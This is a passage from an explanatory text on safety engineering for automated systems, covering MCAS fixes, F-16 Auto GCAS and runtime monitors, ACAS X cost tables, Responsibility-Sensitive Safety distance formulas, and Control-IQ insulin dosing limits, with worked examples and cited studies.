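| The software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | A single faulty sensor triggering MCAS | Both sensors giving the same wrong reading |
| MCAS activates once, and cannot do so again until the angle of attack has returned to low | Repeated commands adding up | One unnecessary push |
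| MCAS stops moving the stabiliser at a set position | A push too strong for the pilots to counter with the control column | A smaller push that they still have to correct |

When two sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so it shuts MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that this is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A function essential to flight would need a third sensor to outvote the faulty one.

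The limit on the stabiliser's position is probably the most valuable of the three, because it restricts the damage whatever the cause of the failure, while the sensor comparison deals with one known cause. Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and can shut down a false stabiliser command, even one caused by a fault in a single chip.

Leeham News stresses that small changes were enough to make a false MCAS activation harmless, which makes the original design harder to excuse. The system's rules were not learned from data and were short enough for an engineer to read. Rudin makes a good case for readable models, but a readable rule is safer only if someone asks what it will do when its input is false.

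### A simple guard for a complex controller

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce a general design.

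Engineers call this design a runtime monitor, runtime assurance or, in its classic form, the Simplex architecture. It has three parts. A complex controller does the normal work and can be a human, a conventional program or a neural network. A simple backup controller can perform one safe manoeuvre. A monitor continuously checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe, and hands control to the backup just before that stops being true.

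In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller. The monitor predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. The backup rolls the wings level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Once the jet is on a safe path, the pilot gets control back.

The main advantage is that engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup to the highest standard, so they can replace the complex controller without repeating that work. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that the design still requires some confidence in the complex controller.

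### When to take over

A monitor that waits until a rule is broken is useless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but nothing can now prevent the crash. A car is safe only if it can still stop, which means

v² ≤ 2ad

where v is its speed, a is its strongest braking and d is the distance to the wall.

At 30 metres per second, with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs about 56 metres to stop. If the monitor takes over 50 metres from the wall, the car still hits it at 10 metres per second. If the monitor takes over at 200 metres, it overrides a careful driver who planned to brake gently at 3 m/s² and needed only 150 metres. The best moment to take over is a little before the 56-metre point, with a margin for measurement error and delay, since a half-second delay alone adds 15 metres.

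Automatic recoveries are harder to time in fighters because their pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the US Air Force gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because an unexpected pull-up in close formation could cause a crash, and pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

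Uber's system delayed hard braking by one second regardless of how much time was left. Auto GCAS also waits, but it is designed to act while its backup manoeuvre can still work.

During development, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If real emergencies resemble the tests, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560, by the formula used for Waymo's school buses. That is very good for a last resort, since the alternative is usually a crash, though it would be poor for a system that flew the aircraft all the time.

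### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division repeated that count at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reported on 2 December that Israel would install the system. The figure may be several years old, because Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals but describes the system's introduction on the F-35 in June 2019 as still to come. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the US government's count, which is slightly lower at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

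A few of these pilots might have recovered without help. The student in Arizona regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and helped pull up. But by Shapiro's account he had less than four seconds to live when the system acted, so it is reasonable to credit the system with saving him. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, and both counts already exceed that.

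The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, found that the analysis had left out the hours flown by each type of aircraft, so nobody could calculate accident rates. He added the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Installation began only in 2014. A decision not to use a machine can also cause deaths, but nobody held a hearing about the pilots who died during the delay.

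The US Navy's Super Hornets already have a system that warns of approaching terrain, but a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy now believes automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal accidents over the past two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS, an automatic recovery system, on those jets.

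### From rules to a table of costs

Unlike the ground, another aircraft may turn, climb or descend at any moment. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the projected paths come too close, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and advises the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough vertical distance. It assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds.

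*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) cites estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's contradictory instructions instead of those from TCAS.

TCAS also gives many needless alerts in busy airspace. Engineers have found it hard to correct because its many if-then rules interact, and changing one can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces those rules with a table of numbers. For each situation, the table gives each possible piece of advice a score for how bad the outcome is expected to be, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

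The airliner version describes each situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advice already in force, and the time until the two aircraft are close horizontally. Reducing all horizontal movement to that one time keeps the table small enough to compute.

The designers also need a model of what may happen next. Their model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with small changes more likely than large ones, and that the pilot's delay in responding is also random. The designers assign a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to each act of giving, strengthening or reversing an alert.

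A computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. The costs there are known, because the aircraft either collide or do not. One step earlier, the cost of advice a in situation s is

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost of the advice, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best advice in that situation. The computer repeats this for each earlier step until the table is full. It does all of this before the flight, so the aircraft only has to look up the answers.

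### Whether to alert or wait

In flight, the system does not know exactly which situation it is in, because its measurements contain errors. It therefore gives each possible situation a probability b(s) and averages the costs:

expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × J(s, a)

In an invented example, another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same altitude, either slightly above or slightly below. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. Alerting and moving away from the other aircraft leaves a 0.1 percent chance of collision, so the expected penalty is 10 + 10 = 20. Alerting and moving towards it leaves a 4 percent chance, so the expected penalty is 10 + 400 = 410. Waiting a few seconds leaves a 0.5 percent chance of collision and a 50 percent chance that the system has to alert later, so the expected penalty is 50 + 5 = 55.

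| Advice | Cost if the other aircraft is above | Cost if it is below | Expected cost at 50% above | Expected cost at 95% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 410 | 20 | 215 | 390.5 |
| Descend | 20 | 410 | 215 | 39.5 |
| Wait | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

When the other aircraft is equally likely to be above or below, waiting is much better than guessing. Once the probability that it is above exceeds about 91 percent, the system should tell the pilot to descend. Katz and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a simplified version of the real table. When two aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude, it is better to delay the alert until it is clear which will end up higher.

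In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the car at the crossing acted only on the other driver's most likely manoeuvre. An aircraft that did the same would descend even at 60 percent, for an expected cost of 176. Using the average avoids that mistake because it includes the less likely possibility and how bad it would be.

However, the average makes waiting look somewhat better than it is, because the computer fills in the table as if measurements would always show the exact situation from then on. They may be just as unclear a few seconds later.

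The costs are value judgements. If the designers in the example raised the cost of an alert from 10 to 100, a correct descent would cost 110 and waiting would cost 100, so the system would never alert in this situation, however high its confidence was. Needless alerts cause some harm, since pilots who get too many may stop trusting them, and someone has to decide how many are worth one avoided collision. An advantage of ACAS X is that this decision is a number that a regulator can find and question, whereas in TCAS it is spread across many rules.

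ACAS X also gives no advice when a collision is imminent and neither a climb nor a descent can prevent it, because the table penalizes alerts and an alert would change nothing. Uber's software was built on similar reasoning and did not brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid. This reasoning is defensible for two airliners, whose collision will probably kill everyone at any speed, but it was a serious error for a car, because a slower impact is much less likely to kill a pedestrian.

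When both aircraft have such a system, they must not both climb. The aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its maneuver first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The second aircraft then adds a large penalty to every climb in its table.

ACAS X seems to reduce alerts without reducing safety, which is its main aim. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X improved overall safety in simulated comparisons and, on one set of encounters, cut alerts from 252,656 to 121,267. These results depend on how well the simulated encounters represent real traffic. Researchers built the newer encounter models from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental US. Those recordings are a strong basis for modelling ordinary airliners, but a weaker one for new kinds of aircraft that have hardly flown yet.

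### What a proof covers

Commercial aviation requires that the most serious failures happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula as before, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so even if all of them carried the system, the demonstration would take 40 years. Tests alone are therefore not enough, and engineers also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has some property in every case the model allows.

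*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game between two aircraft that decide independently. It proves that if their positions and speeds meet certain conditions, there is always a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This is stronger than any number of simulations because it covers every encounter that meets the conditions, including ones nobody thought to simulate.

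A proof that a safe manoeuvre exists does not show that the table always recommends it. To show that it does, someone has to check the table's advice against the conditions in the proof. The table also covers only a grid of situations, and the system estimates the values in between.

The proof also cannot guarantee that the pilot does what the model assumes. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes a typical assumption, that the aircraft accelerates at a minimum rate until it reaches the advised vertical speed. A pilot may respond late or, like one crew at Überlingen, not follow the advice at all. If an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute 20 seconds before a collision, a pilot who accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity gains about 340 feet by responding after five seconds,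 but only about 210 feet by responding after ten.

An engineer could have correctly proved that MCAS always pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high, but the proof would not have prevented either crash because the measured angle was wrong. Work on a robotic arm for catching space debris found a similar problem, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

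### Learned controllers

Regulators have accepted ACAS X as an international standard, which shows that they will approve a decision rule optimised by a computer rather than written by hand. The rule is easier to approve because it is a fixed table that does not change in flight, testers can look up what it recommends in any situation, and a manufacturer can replace it by loading a new version.

Neural networks are harder to approve. Researchers have trained them to imitate tables like the one in ACAS X because a network takes up much less memory. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates limits on the probability that such a network will lead to a collision, but these limits hold only if aircraft move according to the paper's model of random motion. Other researchers have trained networks by trial and error, without a table. Katz and colleagues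 find that these networks are often brittle and that engineers must tune them carefully to keep them safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* concludes that the general problem of assuring autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

Hobbs and colleagues regard the runtime monitor as the nearest route to certification, because a regulator could approve the monitor without understanding the network. Researchers have also used networks as the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's commands during operation, so nobody has to prove in advance that the backup is safe. In simulated groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

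Engineers use the same approach outside aviation, in safe-distance rules for cars and dose limits for insulin pumps. It works only where a safe backup exists. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle in clear air. The backup must also suit the situation. Cruise's backup of pulling over was unsuitable when a woman was underneath the car.

Most monitors check only for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that they should also check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its trip. A delivery van could avoid every collision on its route and still run out of charge in a tunnel, where stopping is unsafe.

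## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formula for safe distance and for blame

No rule can protect a car from everything other drivers might do. On a three-lane motorway, for instance, a car in the middle lane may have no escape if a neighbouring car steers into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows them should never cause a crash, though it may still be in one. They developed RSS at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance technology that Intel bought in 2017.

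"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that test mileage cannot settle whether self-driving cars are safe enough. It assumes that society would want machines to cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

RSS instead translates a legal idea into mathematics. The duty of care obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Laws usually leave "reasonable" to words, as Britain does with its "careful and competent" driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five common-sense rules:

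1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you. A green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case the rear car is accelerating at that moment, continues to accelerate until it responds, and then brakes less strongly than the front car. The gap must cover the rear car's travel during its response time, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance:

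d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will apply, and B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 1 second, covering 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaching 22 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

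Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 |
| Rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 |

The physics is the same in every row, but a company that assumes its cars have slightly better brakes can let them drive 20 metres closer to the car in front.

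*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, found cases that the formula did not cover. The formula compares where the two cars stop, which is enough if the rear car has the weaker brakes, as the original proof assumes. If the rear car has the better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though it would have stopped sooner. If the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the original formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres, but the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before the two speeds match. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

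### The proper response and who is to blame

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, large enough that two cars drifting towards each other can both respond and stop drifting before they touch. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Each car must then make a "proper response", determined by the distance that became too short last.

If one car was following another, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B. If the cars were side by side, each must stop moving towards the other, and a car keeping to its lane already complies.

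The proof that this works assumes that a car starts from a safe distance. When the distance becomes too short, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment. A car can calculate its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the rules for following another car prevent collisions. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), engineers can also use the safe distance in a runtime monitor as the threshold at which the backup controller takes over.

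If a crash would not have happened had everyone made the proper response, someone must have failed to make it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define that road user as responsible. This is usually the driver who hits someone from behind, but it is the car in front if that car cut in recklessly and the car behind did what it could to avoid the crash. The safe distance is therefore a design limit before a crash and a test of fault afterwards. An investigator with the car's log could check whether the gap fell below 56.5 metres and whether the car braked at 4 m/s² within a second.

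That would make many disputes easier to settle, but the formula assigns blame to vehicles. In the Benavides case, it would have blamed the Tesla for hitting a parked Tahoe, and nobody disputed that. The jury had to divide the fault between the driver and the manufacturer, and RSS has no rule for that. A car that complies with RSS has taken reasonable care only if the assumptions behind the formula's numbers were reasonable.

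Critics suspected that RSS was meant to protect manufacturers. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding and pointed out that a car must give up its right of way to avoid a crash. It may even break traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line. These rules are good evidence that RSS does more than avoid blame.

However, a car is not allowed to avoid one crash by causing another that seems less serious. Shashua argues that judgements of severity are subjective and may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. That is a good reason not to swerve into an occupied car, but a poor one for hitting a child at speed rather than scraping a fence. Shashua says society could add an exception, making whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it.

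### A child behind a parked van

The fourth rule is the hardest to put into numbers. Suppose a child comes out from behind a parked van and first becomes visible 2 metres from the car's path. The car responds after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². To be sure of not hitting the child head-on, the car must be able to stop before the child reaches its path. A child walking at 5 km/h takes 1.44 seconds to reach it, so the car can drive at up to 27 km/h. A child running at 10 km/h takes 0.72 seconds, and the limit falls to about 6 km/h.

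In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out that standard tests use the lower speed, although even young children can run at the higher one. They also find that the RSS documents seem to contradict each other. The 2017 paper rejects worst-case assumptions as too defensive and lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly jump into the road. Elsewhere, a car escapes responsibility only if it stops accelerating once the pedestrian is visible and then averages a lower speed than the pedestrian until the collision. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that this could require cars to drive at less than 10 km/h near parked vehicles.

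Neither version is satisfactory. Under the first, a car that drives past the van at normal speed and kills a child is not to blame, but under the second, most careful human drivers in the same position would be. German law lets drivers trust pedestrians to obey the rules only if the pedestrians are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement, and a car cannot tell whether an undetected pedestrian is an adult.

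Shashua challenged critics to find a crash in which RSS and common sense disagree about blame. He said Mobileye had found none in 37 types of crash that cover 99.4 percent of the 6 million crashes in a federal study. The case of the hidden child is a strong candidate for such a crash. A list of crash types also cannot show whether the speeds and braking limits that RSS assumes are fair.

Koopman and colleagues suggest varying a car's caution with the circumstances. Traffic would come to a standstill if cars treated every parked vehicle as if it hid a child. A child is less likely to run out in the middle of the night than when children are playing nearby, and a ball rolling into the road should make a car slow to a crawl. This is closer to what good drivers do, but someone must still decide how small a chance of a child running out the car may ignore.

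### Errors in perception

The proof applies to planning, so it assumes that the car has detected everything relevant. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead is not guaranteed to follow even the first rule. RSS also requires a stopped car in a dangerous situation not to start moving. In the Cruise crash, applying that rule to pedestrians would have kept the car still, but only if its software had detected the woman underneath.

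Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such errors can cause crashes and aim for fewer than one per billion hours. They propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, which decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes a given type of error with probability p per hour, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

6cp²

where c is 1 if the systems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. The formula covers both missed dangers and false alarms. With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 1, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Engineers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

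If c is 100, the limit is 60 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the systems fail differently, since metal objects may confuse radar but not cameras. This argument is plausible for bad weather and stray reflections, but much less plausible for situations that no designer considered, such as a person under the car.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) replied for Intel that many perception errors do not matter. For example, the car should drive the same way whether or not it detects an object 50 metres from the road. When an object's label keeps changing, the car can prepare for the worst behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable under any of the labels. Doing so would have been a real improvement in the Tempe crash, but it cannot help when the sensors miss an object altogether.

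### Drivers who break the assumptions

A rear car that keeps 56.5 metres is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 5 metres less, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. The rear car cannot measure in advance how hard the front car can brake. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why either car may not stop as expected, including better tyres fitted after purchase, a boulder that stops the front car abruptly, and ice under the rear car's wheels only.

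The calculated safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 metres, when the front car can barely brake and the rear car has excellent grip, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. A car that always kept the worst-case distance would be impractical on a dry summer day.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that drivers already make reasonable assumptions about each other, and that when someone violates those assumptions, the fifth rule still obliges a car to avoid a crash if it can. They also admit that one kind of crash has no clear culprit. In it, a car follows another at a safe distance, the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The leader broke the rules but was not in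 the collision. This is a gap in the model's definition more than a responsibility gap, because most people would blame the leading driver.

### Keeping traffic moving

Longer gaps mean fewer cars per lane. If every car is 5 metres long and drives at 20 m/s, a gap of 56.5 metres lets about 1,170 cars an hour pass a given point. The two-second rule gives a gap of 40 metres and about 1,600 cars. With the stronger rear brakes, RSS requires 36.3 metres and allows about 1,740, so whether RSS slows traffic depends mainly on the values chosen for the formula. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the formula to air taxis, also notes that its effect on traffic flow "is not guaranteed".

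*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) addresses traffic flow with a version of the formula for human drivers. Conventional emergency brakes act hard and at the last moment, so engineers set them to ignore doubtful detections. The proposed system would start braking gently as soon as the gap became unsafe. A false alarm would then do little harm, so the system could respond to weaker evidence. This addresses the false alarms that worried Uber well, but it addresses road capacity less fully, because braking that builds up slowly needs a longer gap. The paper estimates that the system could prevent about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, assuming it would fail in no more than 1 percent of dangerous situations.

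### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Weast adds that they should reflect local ideas of safe driving, which differ between countries. Another reason for outside control is that a company setting its own parameters also sets the standard its cars must meet under RSS.

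In practice, engineers often make the choice. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes researchers who chose the rear car's braking so that the formula roughly matched a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. Their values give about 48 metres at 100 km/h, and the rule of thumb gives 50. That is a sensible choice, but it means the formula's answer came from custom. Graubohm and colleagues found that European and American rules gave little concrete guidance on speed near hidden pedestrians. They argue that such decisions are beyond developers' competence and need broad public agreement.

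IEEE 2846, the main international standard on the subject, leaves much of the choice open. IEEE, an engineering association, published it in 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users may move in common situations, and developers can use them with various safety models. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to find and check suitable values, but IEEE warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

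Weast chaired the group behind IEEE 2846 for more than two years before a Waymo employee took over in 2022, as IEEE (2022) reported. In May 2026 the group published an amendment, 2846a, that covers more situations and road users. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye or Intel. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. The voting companies know the technology well, but their votes lack the public authority that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind. In China, an industry alliance approved a standard in 2019 that uses RSS to define safe distance and proper response, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

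Researchers continue to extend the model. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate critical situations for testing driving software, and distinguishes the RSS distance from the shorter one at which braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. Delay matters there because an extra half-second would raise the safe distance in the worked example from 56.5 to about 73 metres.

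Other work tries to replace fixed parameters. Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hill, each with its own proven distance. The proof then holds if the car has identified the conditions correctly. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that fixed values are too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones, and proposes using a vision-language model to adapt the limits to the surroundings. Such limits could suit the road much better, but a regulator could no longer approve one set of numbers in advance and would also have to judge how reliably the model recognises ice.

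## Automated insulin delivery, dosing within fixed limits

A pump that sets insulin doses automatically relies on assumptions about its wearer's body and about what the wearer will eat and do, just as a car that keeps a safe distance relies on assumptions about how hard other cars will brake.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Several hours without insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids in the blood. Halting delivery is therefore a much less dependable fallback for a pump than stopping is for a car.

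### What the algorithm cannot know

An automated system links a sensor, an algorithm and a pump in a loop. The sensor sits under the skin and estimates glucose, usually every five minutes. The algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, and the pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin without anyone approving the change. Control-IQ, an algorithm from the Californian company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It adjusts the flow based on current and predicted readings and can give extra insulin, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

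The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where levels lag several minutes behind those in the blood, and its readings are typically off by about a tenth. Meals are a bigger problem. Most commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning the user enters the carbohydrate in each meal and the algorithm handles the rest. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* that people often misjudge or forget these entries. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) note in *Fully closed-loop systems* that exercise is hard to predict and can interfere with a dose already given for a meal.

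Insulin under the skin also acts slowly. It peaks after about an hour and keeps working for several hours. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so someone who has had too much has to eat sugar.

### One dose, with and without the limits

When Control-IQ predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL, it can give a correction dose. In simplified form the calculation is

dose = 0.6 × ((G − 110) / F − A)

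where G is the predicted glucose, 110 is the target, F is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose, and A is the number of units still active from earlier doses.

A hypothetical patient's glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin. The algorithm predicts a glucose level of 230 mg/dL. She has finished digesting her last meal, but 2 units of the insulin delivered for it are still active.

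| Rule | Dose now (units) | Total active (units) | Final glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the full difference | 3.0 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Subtract active insulin | 1.0 | 3.0 | 110 |
| Subtract active insulin, then give 60 percent | 0.6 | 2.6 | 126 |

The first dose could kill her. The second is right if every number is exact. But if the sensor reads 20 percent too high, her glucose is actually 192, not 230, and the second dose would lower it to 72, close to the usual threshold of 70 for low glucose. The third would leave her at 88. Giving 60 percent leaves her glucose slightly high if the sensor is accurate, but helps protect her from low glucose if it reads too high.

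Control-IQ also limits each automatic correction to 6 units and gives at most one an hour. If it predicts glucose below 70, it suspends the background flow of insulin. If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a rate that the patient and her doctor had programmed. Engineers use a similar monitor and backup in aircraft.

Suspending delivery gives limited protection. If the patient's background rate is 1 unit an hour, stopping it for an hour withholds only 1 unit, enough to lower glucose by 40 mg/dL. The count of active insulin and the maximum dose are more valuable because they limit insulin before it enters the body. The preset rate also has a weakness, because if glucose was already falling when the signal dropped out, the pump delivers insulin that the algorithm would have withheld.

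### From the 2019 trial to meals nobody announces

The main early evidence for Control-IQ came from a six-month randomised trial that Brown and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. The trial enrolled 168 people aged 14 or over and compared the system with a pump and sensor that did not adjust doses automatically. Time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59 percent in the control group. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* adds that time with low glucose also fell and that every participant completed the study.

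Nobody in either group had a severe low. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, failed. The algorithm can increase the dose, but it cannot correct a delivery failure like this one. A trial of this size can measure average glucose well but is poor at detecting rare faults. The 112 people in the automated group used the system for a total of only about 56 person-years, so by the formula applied earlier to Waymo and school buses, the trial shows only that severe lows happen less than about once in 19 person-years of use.

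Later studies support the average. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a gain of 11.75 percentage points, but no clear reduction in daytime lows. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 users, whose automation was active for a median of 94.2 percent of the time, leaving almost an hour and a half a day without it. The study included only users with a year of data, so it left out people who gave up early.

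Researchers are now trying to remove the meal entries. In the CLOSE IT trial, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*) gave adults an open-source system and had them announce meals for 12 weeks. Half then stopped announcing for another 12. Lal and colleagues report that, in preliminary results, those who stopped spent 66 percent of the time in range, compared with 69 percent for the others. The adjusted difference was −2.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.2 to 1.7, so the true loss of time in range could be anywhere from nothing to about an hour and a half a day. That is probably a worthwhile trade for someone who often forgets to enter meals.

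Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies and found that software typically takes 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. The median algorithm detected 88 percent of meals, so it would miss about one meal every three days for someone who eats three times a day. About one detection in 14 was false. Much of this evidence comes from simulations.

The open-source algorithm reduces the harm from a wrong estimate by delivering insulin gradually. As glucose rises, it gives a series of very small doses and cuts the background flow to compensate, so part of each dose is background insulin delivered early.

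People with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make some insulin, have also tried systems that don't require meal entries. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 52.8 percent of the time in the target glucose range with such a system and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment. The one severe low in the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out a larger trial that aims to enrol 244 people.

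### Faults that came to light after approval

Tandem has had to correct its pumps several times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Fault | Effect | Scale |
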